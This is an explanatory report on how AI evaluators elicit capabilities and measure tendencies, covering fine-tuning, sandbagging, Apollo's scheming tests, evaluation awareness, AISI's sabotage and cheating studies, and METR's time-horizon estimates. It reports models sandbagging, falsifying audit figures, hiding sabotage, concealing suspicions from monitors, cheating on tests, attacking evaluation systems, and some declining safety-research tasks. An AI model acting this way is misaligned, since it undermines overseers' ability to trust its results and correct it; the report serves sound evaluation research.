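In 2025, while preparing to release gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI fine-tuned o4-mini, one of its closed models, to see how dangerous it could become. METR (2025) reviewed the method using an early draft of OpenAI's paper, details of the training data and transcripts of o4-mini's tests after fine-tuning. OpenAI then applied the method to gpt-oss.

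METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. On METR's advice, OpenAI reported how often the model refused before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell refusals from lack of ability. It also trained the model on tasks more similar to ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR had recommended this because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had scored below experts. METR could therefore improve the elicitation without fine-tuning a model itself, but it only considered changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

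METR's own tests of closed models have relied on evidence other than fine-tuning. METR (2026) doesn't list fine-tuning as part of the access it received to GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

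Reading a model's reasoning is a sensible way to check for sandbagging if the model has to think about when and how to underperform. It wouldn't reveal a habit that training had built directly into the weights, as in Cedar, whose transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without being specifically trained to, though they don't offer this as a firm assurance.

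Evaluators with ordinary black-box access can't fine-tune a model, and companies have some reason to be cautious about letting them. Charnock and colleagues point out that a leaked training set, or leaked notes on how an evaluator got round a model's safeguards, could help an attacker. But some companies have let paying customers fine-tune closed models, as Microsoft did with GPT-4o on its Azure service. It is hard to justify giving an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement less access than a customer, unless the company worries mainly about what the evaluator would publish.

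### Whether the lack of fine-tuning matters

The case for fine-tuning is strongest when a company plans to publish the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify such a model. To fine-tune a closed model, an attacker would have to steal the weights or use a fine-tuning API. Sandbagging is a separate concern, since a model could hide an ability from evaluators even if no attacker had access to its weights.

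One objection is that companies now train their models so heavily that an outsider's fine-tuning would add little. OpenAI's experiment is a good test of this because the company tried hard to make gpt-oss dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialised biology data. They didn't expect a dramatic change in general ability, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning.

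The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of written questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The fine-tuned version remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues briefly tried ordinary fine-tuning on examples, along with better scaffolds, and found them "minimally effective", so they relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Overall, the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, an existing OpenAI model, and OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model remained below its "High" risk threshold in both fields.

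These results partly support the objection. Much of an attacker's gain from fine-tuning would be a model that doesn't refuse, and an evaluator can measure that gain by testing a version without safeguards. The remaining gains in biology came from a developer with better methods and more computing power than AISI or METR could use in a two-week test. But the results cover only one model from 2025, and an attacker with stolen weights could keep working on them for years.

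The objection is much weaker for sandbagging. OpenAI was mostly trying to add to what gpt-oss could do, and had no particular reason to think the model was hiding anything. An evaluator looking for a hidden ability doesn't need to teach the model much. In AISI's study, training on one example was enough to unlock Cedar's hidden ability, which the blue team's prompts had done little to bring out, and this took a tiny fraction of OpenAI's budget. If the score doesn't change after training on an example of the right task, that is better evidence that the ability is missing than another hundred failed prompts would be.

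A version of the model without safeguards doesn't fill this gap and could make it worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model not to refuse might remove only open refusals and leave it underperforming in ways that are harder to see. In their game, further training against refusals didn't recover any of the hidden ability.

However, fine-tuning can also fail to reveal what the most capable models can do. Training a model on another model's examples may disrupt the style of reasoning it has developed, so a score that stays flat or falls could mean that the training did damage. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a model may also do best with strategies no human would use, in which case imitating human solutions would hold it back. On tasks at the limit of what experts can do, there may be nobody who can write a good example.

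Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples if a program can check the result, such as whether an agent found a flag. But the model has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reward. AISI paid $10 per run for long hacking attempts. At that price, a model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000 per success. A model that sandbagged consistently might never succeed.

Time is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power. The blue team had two person-weeks for fine-tuning and still didn't get to the example that would have exposed Oak. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Four people working eight hours a day would have had 128 person-hours for the whole evaluation, including the long hacking runs, so they would have needed to prepare their training examples before they got access to the model.

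## Elicitation when the question is what a model tends to do

If a model breaks into a network after training on one example, the evaluator learns that it can, but not whether it would do so unasked. A propensity evaluation tests what a model does when it has a choice.

To show an ability, an evaluator needs only one good result. If one prompt in a hundred produces a working attack, the model can write the attack, and the ninety-nine failures don't change that. A tendency is a rate across many situations, so it depends on how common each situation is. If situation s makes up a share w_s of a model's use, and the model misbehaves in it with probability p_s, the overall rate is

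rate = Σ w_s × p_s.

The ability corresponds to the largest p_s, and putting more pressure on the model helps an evaluator find it. But if the pressure comes from a situation that rarely arises, w_s is tiny and the result is weak evidence about the overall rate. A rare situation can still matter if a single failure would be catastrophic.

### One scenario under three instructions

Suppose an agent keeps a factory's environmental records. One pollution reading is above the legal limit, an auditor has asked for the month's figures, and the agent could alter the reading before sending it. An evaluator runs the scenario 100 times under each of three instructions, with these invented results:

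| Instruction | False reports in 100 runs | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: keeping the factory open is your only goal, and nothing else matters | 40 | The model can see that a false figure would help, and can produce one |
| Weak: try to keep the factory open | 5 | An ordinary business goal is sometimes enough |
| None: send the auditor the figures | 0 | Without a goal, the rate is probably below 3% |

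The 40 false reports are poor evidence about ordinary use, because the model could have read "nothing else matters" as an order to put honesty aside. It might have been following that order rather than showing a tendency to deceive. An evaluator learns more about a model's tendencies when it resists a strong instruction. If all 100 reports had been honest, the evaluator could reasonably expect honesty under weaker instructions too, unless the wording had made the model realise it was being tested.

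Real users do write forceful instructions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what its own staff had asked for, and that this could be more pronounced when the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) stressed persistence. Suppose 1% of factories use the strong instruction, 19% use the weak one and 80% use neither. With false-report rates of 40%, 5% and 0% respectively, the expected overall rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.19 × 5% + 0.80 × 0%, or 1.35%.

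Most of the uncertainty comes from the condition without a goal, which produced no false reports in 100 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would add 2.4 percentage points to the total, more than the other two conditions combined. The evaluator should therefore spend any extra money on runs without a goal, and would need about 3,000 of them with no false reports to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. An evaluator measuring ability would instead spend it on the conditions in which the model is most likely to succeed.

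### Apollo's tests of scheming

In Apollo Research's 2025 report *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the goals in the system prompt significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. One example of a strong goal statement begins "Your only goal is X". GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It also underperformed in tests where a good score would have led to the removal of capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. It did these things less often than the earlier o3.

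Comparisons like this one are easier to interpret than the rates themselves. If Apollo puts two models in the same artificial scenario, the artificiality affects both, although perhaps not equally. Apollo can also compare a model's behaviour with and without an incentive to misbehave.

Apollo's early tests were more plainly about ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Apollo gave GPT-4o 14 tasks that tested whether it could reason about itself and other people's beliefs. In some, the model had to notice that it couldn't succeed without modifying itself or a future copy, and then do so. GPT-4o reasoned well about beliefs when answering questions but did poorly when it had to apply such reasoning as an agent. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming. But Apollo had used basic agents with "modest capability elicitation effort", and a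 claim that a model can't do something needs more elicitation than almost any other claim.

Apollo Research bases its tests on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A developer might argue that its model can't reason its way to scheming, that the model couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that the developer's controls would stop it. Until about November 2024, Apollo mainly built tests for the first argument. It then found that several frontier models were capable of in-context scheming, which means scheming when the situation in the prompt gives them reason to. By the end of 2024, Apollo no longer thought it could make the first argument about leading models in general. It recommended that developers monitor the reasoning of their most capable models, and began testing whether models could do harm, for example by training a hidden backdoor into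 another AI system.

The 2024 finding was about what models could do, so strong instructions were a legitimate way to obtain it. One clear case of scheming is enough to refute the general claim that models can't scheme, but it doesn't show how often the same models would scheme for an ordinary customer.

### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

Apollo has also studied ordinary abilities, and in one project it treated the amount of elicitation as a variable. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo and MATS, a research training programme, predicted how well agents would perform in January 2026. They fitted a straight line from models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and then an S-shaped curve from those ratings to benchmark scores.

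For low elicitation, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best results other teams had published. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

They forecast that the best models would reach 54% on that benchmark with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast was far below the 76.8% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in February 2026, the top result in a run that used one simple agent for every model (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Models reached the high-elicitation figure slightly later than forecast. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% the following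 April, according to the results collected in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

The forecast gap between low and high elicitation was 33 points, but for Claude Opus 4.5 the two published scores were about 4 points apart. The comparison is rough because the simple agent was not the one Apollo had used. Still, the most likely explanation is that newer models plan and check their work without a scaffold that prompts them to. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models' use of extra compute and might be too conservative.

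They also expected low-elicitation agents to reach 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists ten models above that level by September 2026, with Claude Opus 5 at 97%. All ten ran in a minimal scaffold whose only tool was a command line. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on 35 of the challenges.

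In early 2025, better elicitation showed what simpler set-ups would achieve a year or so later, which supports AISI's idea of using elicitation for forecasting. There is no equivalent reason to expect that deception seen today under a strong instruction will appear next year without one, because developers train models not to deceive as well as to be more capable.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and evaluation awareness

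Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage before its release in July 2026. According to OpenAI, Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than GPT-5.5 and other recent OpenAI models. In one sandbagging test, Apollo gave the model an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy didn't drop. This is good evidence that the model doesn't sandbag in response to that incentive, but a model might hide an ability for a reason Apollo hadn't thought of, so evaluators also want to use fine-tuning.

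In another sandbagging test, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. OpenAI treats this as a form of metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In separate research that drew on Apollo's evaluations, OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but decides that the test rewards following every instruction. Such a model might obey a dangerous request that it would refuse from a real customer. Another model might behave well only because it has guessed what the evaluator wants. Discarding every sample in which the model suspects a test wouldn't solve the problem, because evaluators may only know about the suspicions the model writes down.

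Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol stated that it was in an alignment evaluation in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware of being tested, which would make its good behaviour more convincing. Or it may have been just as aware but mentioned it less often in its reasoning, which would leave evaluators without a warning sign.

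Overlooking a model's unstated suspicions can lead evaluators to underestimate how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 samples, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test only in the 16 samples where it says so, it misbehaves in 2 of the other 84, or 2.4%. If it also suspects one in 44 more without saying so, only 40 samples remain, and the rate is 5%.

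Other results in OpenAI's account cast some doubt on the reassuring reading. OpenAI used another model to look for metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning across a set of evaluations, and found slightly more than in GPT-5.5. Metagaming includes thoughts about grading that have nothing to do with alignment tests, so the increase is consistent with Apollo's result, but it doesn't suggest that the model has stopped thinking about evaluators.

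There is also some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can control what appears in its reasoning. When asked to follow rules such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 1.3% of reasoning texts of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Because these rates are so low, deliberate concealment is unlikely to explain most of the 27-point fall. But training could change how a model reasons so that it stops mentioning its suspicions without meaning to hide them. OpenAI tracks stated metagaming during training partly because such reasoning may not remain readable.

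Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by using real situations. OpenAI took past conversations and had the new model write the next turn, and metagaming almost disappeared. This method works for ordinary behaviour, but few past conversations gave a model a chance to sabotage something important.

### AISI's measurements of tendencies

AISI's researchers built scenarios in which models could act against people's wishes. The models usually didn't, so the researchers changed the scenarios until some models misbehaved. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can lead to "circular analysis", in which evaluators draw conclusions from a scenario they selected because it produced the behaviour.

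Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and runs each 50 times. If the true rate of misbehaviour is 2% in all of them, the worst version will usually show at least three cases, or 6%, by chance. The evaluator then removes the threat from that version, runs it another 50 times and finds one case, or 2%. The threat had no effect, but it appears to have tripled the rate because the evaluator used the same runs to choose the worst version and to measure its rate. Tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score is the same mistake.

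To limit the problem, the researchers tried each change on randomly chosen versions of a scenario and randomly chosen models. They then varied 12 features independently across 11 scenarios and 23 models, and collected more than 600,000 samples. Some features should matter to a model that acts strategically, such as a goal of its own or a threat to replace it. Others, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should not. They estimated the effects with the formula

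log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where p is the probability of misbehaviour, b is a starting level for the model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. The formula measures changes in odds, so a rise from 1% to 5% counts for much more than one from 50% to 54%. In the factory example, moving from the weak to the strong instruction raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:3, or about 13-fold.

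Giving the model a goal, or making its goals conflict with people's, had some of the largest effects. These features increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where they made a clear difference, so Apollo's finding about GPT-5 probably applies to many other models. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect. This is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences, although the scenarios often signalled the effectiveness of misbehaviour less clearly than a conflict or a threat.

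Even a large effect can have an innocent cause. In one scenario, a user wanted an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. Conflicting goals had an especially strong effect on recent Claude models here, which often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. The researchers counted this as acting against the user's wishes, but it may have been ordinary caution.

AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had one model play the user and simulate the computer while another did the research. The simulating model's instructions included the line "Your ultimate goal as an auditor is to find misalignment", which sometimes led it to distort harmless tasks. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into one to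 teach the model to solve students' homework problems instead of helping them learn.

The team therefore removed the pressure from some of the ordinary research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then refused less often, but an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly more. The team found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, with or without the pressure.

The simulating model could also rewind a conversation and try again when the tested model refused or wrote that it might be in a test. Suppose the tested model wrote this in the first two branches of a conversation but not in the third. Its rate of stated awareness would be 0% if only the last branch counted, 67% if the branches were averaged, and 100% if any branch was enough. AISI reports all three figures. An evaluator who reported only the last branch could make a test look more convincing just by rewinding.

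In 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* described 297 scenarios that did not prompt the model towards sabotage. It also described a harder "continuation" test, in which the model takes over work where sabotage has already begun. The table combines these results with those OpenAI published for its own models.

| Model | Sabotage without prompting | Continued existing sabotage | Hid it from the user when continuing |
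|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 0% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None confirmed | About 1% | 76% |

For the three Claude models, the last column covers only cases in which the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage.

The continuation test pressures a model through what it appears to have already done, much as Apollo pressures models by giving them strong goals in their instructions. AISI considers the test less direct evidence about spontaneous sabotage, but a model could inherit another's work in practice. An evaluator would want the second model to notice the problem and report it.

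Opus 4.7's zero may be less reassuring than it looks, because Kirk, Souly and colleagues report in the research paper with the same title that an early version of the model showed notably high evaluation awareness without being asked. All four Claude models could also reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked to. Souly and colleagues had earlier made the simulated computer realistic enough that models struggled to tell it from real use on everyday tasks, but the sabotage scenarios still stood out because the stakes were so high. That kind of suspicion may be unavoidable, but it undermines the test less if the model would be equally suspicious of a real task with such high stakes.

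### METR's focus on ability

METR has mostly measured ability, which lets it avoid some of these difficulties. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, an evaluator doesn't need to know whether it would try. METR relied on this reasoning in 2024 when it suggested that a time horizon below one hour made substantial risk unlikely.

The argument becomes less useful as models improve. METR could not put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, and Apollo had already given up the general claim that leading models can't scheme. A model's tendencies can also interfere with measurements of its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks so often that METR did not consider the resulting time horizon reliable. An evaluator who starts with ability may therefore have to deal with the model's behavior before finishing the measurement.

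### Whether AISI's checklist applies to tendencies

AISI designed its elicitation checklist to bring out what models can do, but much of its advice on running experiments also applies to testing what they tend to do. Pilot studies and a planned analysis are just as useful, and reporting negative results matters even more. If an evaluator tried 20 scenarios and describes only the one in which the model lied, readers will greatly overestimate the tendency. In a propensity test, the baseline, which is the model's behaviour without added pressure, may also be the main result.

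Evaluators still need to look for egregious failures, such as a model misunderstanding the scenario. In the AISI case study, an automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of those runs found only false alarms. Any fix should make the scenario clearer or more realistic without making misbehaviour more likely.

In a propensity test a refusal is a finding, whereas METR's capability rules let an evaluator remove it or count it as a success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, for instance when its aim was to make models less autonomous, and a company that relied on them for such work would want to know. A version without safeguards suits a test of ability but could mislead an evaluator about tendencies, because it lacks those refusals and the training that removed them may have changed other behaviour too.

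The instruction to exhaust useful prompting techniques doesn't suit measuring how often a model does something. An evaluator who keeps changing the prompt until a model deceives someone has found a prompt that produces deception, and each further attempt makes the scenario less typical. A better rule would be to stop once the sample is large enough for the decision and the model can't easily tell the scenario from real use. AISI's sabotage tests don't yet meet the second condition.

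Extra effort is useful when searching for situations that trigger misbehaviour. A model might sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught, and a thousand ordinary scenarios could miss this. Souly and colleagues suggest trying harder to elicit misaligned behaviour while keeping the scenarios realistic. A successful search shows that a dangerous situation exists, and the evaluator can describe it to the developer. To estimate how often the model would misbehave, the evaluator would also need scenarios that weren't used in the search and some idea of how often such situations arise in real use.

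## Checking, scoring and documenting test runs

A hacking test usually gives each run a pass or a fail, and either result can mislead. An agent may fail because the test set-up is broken, for instance when a program it needs is missing, or because the model refuses to attack anything. Both problems make the model look weaker than it is. An agent may also pass by cheating, for instance by finding the flag in an online write-up of the challenge, which makes the model look stronger than it is.

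These errors can partly cancel out, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, 6 of them by cheating, and fails the other 60, 10 because of a faulty set-up and 14 because it refused the task. The raw success rate is 40%. In the 70 runs where the agent made an honest attempt under fair conditions, it succeeded 34 times, or 49%. Its true rate across all 100 runs could be anywhere from 34% to 64%, depending on how many of the other 30 it would have passed under the same conditions.

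To sort the runs, an evaluator has to examine the transcripts, or logs, which record the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it ran and the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides a log's contents by whether the benchmark, the scaffold or the model produced them. Someone tracing a failure can then decide whether to repair the task or the scaffold, or to conclude that the model lacks the skill.

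### Failed runs

METR's 2024 guidelines let evaluators repair or excuse many spurious failures besides crashes and refusals. An agent may wait for an approval that nobody will give, or do half the job and suggest that a person finish it. It may assume that a hard task must contain a mistake. A long queue for the model can also spoil a run, because something the agent was using may have expired by the time the model replies.

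Some problems are visible in the scores without reading any transcripts. METR treats it as a warning sign if an agent often fails easy tasks or sometimes passes very hard ones. Another is when scores vary widely across repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may be ambiguous, or a lucky guess may be enough to score well. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is about what people would expect.

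*Implications of GPT-5 Benchmark Saturation*, a blog post by the vendor Sparkco, reports that in 2025 METR judged about 25–35% of GPT-5's failures to be spurious, and that the model's time horizon rose when METR excluded the faulty tasks.

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes a way to check far more runs than people could read. AISI gave nine models from two developers ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If that were the average, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. The researchers read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and used ordinary programs to measure the length and contents of all the transcripts. They then had another AI model look for particular statements in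 a smaller set.

The worst problem was in a model AISI calls B4, which didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typically typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. A reader who saw only B4's pass rate would have mistaken these refusals for failed hacking attempts.

How much refusals lower a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. AISI's headline score was the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success each time it really tries would solve about 89% of tasks if it never refused. If it refused 30% of attempts at random, the score would fall to about 78%, but if it refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks, the score would fall to about 62%. B4 seems to have been closer to the second pattern, since it hardly ran any commands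 on seven of ten unsolved tasks that AISI examined more closely.

Other models gave up after an initial attempt and said the task was impossible, asked the user for help or offered the user instructions. On unsolved tasks, such messages made up 20–60% of what three of the models wrote. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". Reporting only the setting would have misled readers about how much these models reasoned.

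The newest models from the two developers each solved 55% of the tasks at least once and rarely gave up in the runs AISI scanned. But one of them, B5, had a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts and an explicit refusal in 10%. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same study, gives roughly these figures but assigns them to two different agents. It doesn't mention B4's 30%, so its readers would underestimate the problem.

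AISI didn't correct for the refusals, which METR's guidelines would have required it to do, so it couldn't say how many more tasks B4 would have solved without them. AISI also checked its scanning model only by looking at examples of its output. Cost was not much of an obstacle to scanning more transcripts. Searching 90 long, failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so searching all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,100 at most.

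Reading transcripts also reveals weaknesses that a score can't show. When testing Claude Mythos 5, METR saw the model occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and focus on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

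To see why this matters so much, it helps to know how METR calculates a time horizon. The method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs, as Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is then

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon.

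Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It passes three and fails four without cheating, and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator drops those runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. Judged on these tasks alone, its horizon is above 16 hours if cheating counts as success and below 16 hours under the other two rules.

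For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR gave the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is 8 times the bottom under the standard rule and almost 900 times the bottom if METR drops the cheating runs.

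METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, but it may have cheated because that was quicker. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do, and gives a number far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

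All three estimates also depend on how well METR detected cheating. An undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours isn't a firm lower bound. METR believes the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. A reader who saw only the standard estimate might have been more reassured. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and below Claude Mythos.

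METR's standard rule of counting every cheat as a failure can hide a dangerous ability. It therefore fits poorly with METR's 2024 guidelines, which treat easily fixed failures generously so that evaluators don't overlook such abilities. For a company deciding whether safeguards are adequate, the cautious choice would be to rerun the tasks after closing the loopholes. If there isn't time, publishing all three estimates, as METR did, at least shows how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

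### How AISI and CAISI count cheating

UK AISI published its own results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* on 21 July 2026. It tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview on hacking tasks with set rules, and all five tried to cheat. They searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for leaks and attacked systems that weren't the target, including the ones they were running on. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

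The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives a total of 475 runs per model, so these rates correspond to about 67 and 37 runs.

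CAISI's figures look far lower. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (late 2025), Hamin and Edelman report that a search of CAISI's old test logs found cheating had produced a passing result in at least 0.3% of runs on the Cybench hacking challenges and 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known software flaw.

AISI counts attempts to cheat, however, while CAISI's percentages cover only cheating that worked. CAISI found that attempts were much more common than successes. On Cybench, for example, every model it checked tried to guess the flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their runs, but none guessed correctly. The difference between 14.1% and 0.3% therefore doesn't show that newer models cheat more, or that AISI's tasks are easier to cheat on.

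CAISI's averages also hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks. o4-mini was the only model to pass any task by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug, and it did so five times. That is 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's.

| | METR | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as cheating | Exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies | An out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to reach the goal by a shortcut | Solving a task through a gap between what it should measure and how it works |
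| What the published rate covers | Sol's rate was the highest METR had detected with its ReAct scaffold | Attempts | Successful cheating |
| How evaluators treat it | As failure by default | They review transcripts to keep cheating from inflating published scores | Discard the run if cheating is rare, or mark it as failed if it is common |

CAISI's definition is the broadest because it applies whether or not the model broke a rule or knew it was doing anything wrong. In its *Background* to the study, CAISI explains that going against the evaluator's intent is enough to spoil a measurement. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding. At the time, CAISI's instructions didn't say that the agent had to use that flaw.

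GPT-4o's run is a legitimate success if the task measures whether a model can take down a weakly protected server, since an attacker who wanted the server offline wouldn't care which method worked. But the run is no evidence that the model can exploit a newly published flaw. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the task measures before choosing how to score an unexpected solution.

CAISI's scoring advice in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* makes sense at the cheating rates CAISI found, because dropping 0.3% of runs will hardly change a score. When cheating is common, dropping the cheating runs can remove most of the evidence on the hardest tasks, as happened with Sol. For common cheating, CAISI suggests an automatic judge that marks those runs as failed, which would have given METR its lowest estimate.

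Neither institute relies on models to report their own cheating. When UK AISI asked, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and sometimes it considered whether an action would be cheating before the model went ahead. AISI uses another AI model to monitor each run, and tested this monitor on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

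CAISI began with deliberately oversensitive AI reviewers, such as ones that flagged any internet search. People then checked the flagged runs and tightened the criteria. The AI reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solution to compare with the agent's. CAISI also combines the judgements of several models. A person confirmed every successful cheat in its published figures.

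Evaluators can prevent some cheating by changing the test. CAISI cites an experiment in which Scale AI, a testing company, blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks, and models' performance fell by about 15%. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In hacking tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because it saw in its logs that agents used the internet for legitimate purposes such as looking up documentation. A complete ban on internet access could prevent an agent from showing what it can do under realistic conditions.

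AISI keeps its tests more open, which has caused problems. In one hacking test, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case, in which its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. Agents in a hacking test had acted without permission against real people and organisations. Evaluators can read transcripts afterwards to explain such behaviour, but they can only stop it by monitoring runs as they happen.

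A low rate of detected cheating may mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. METR would worry about this if later models appear to misbehave much less than Sol. It found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

### A shared method for examining logs

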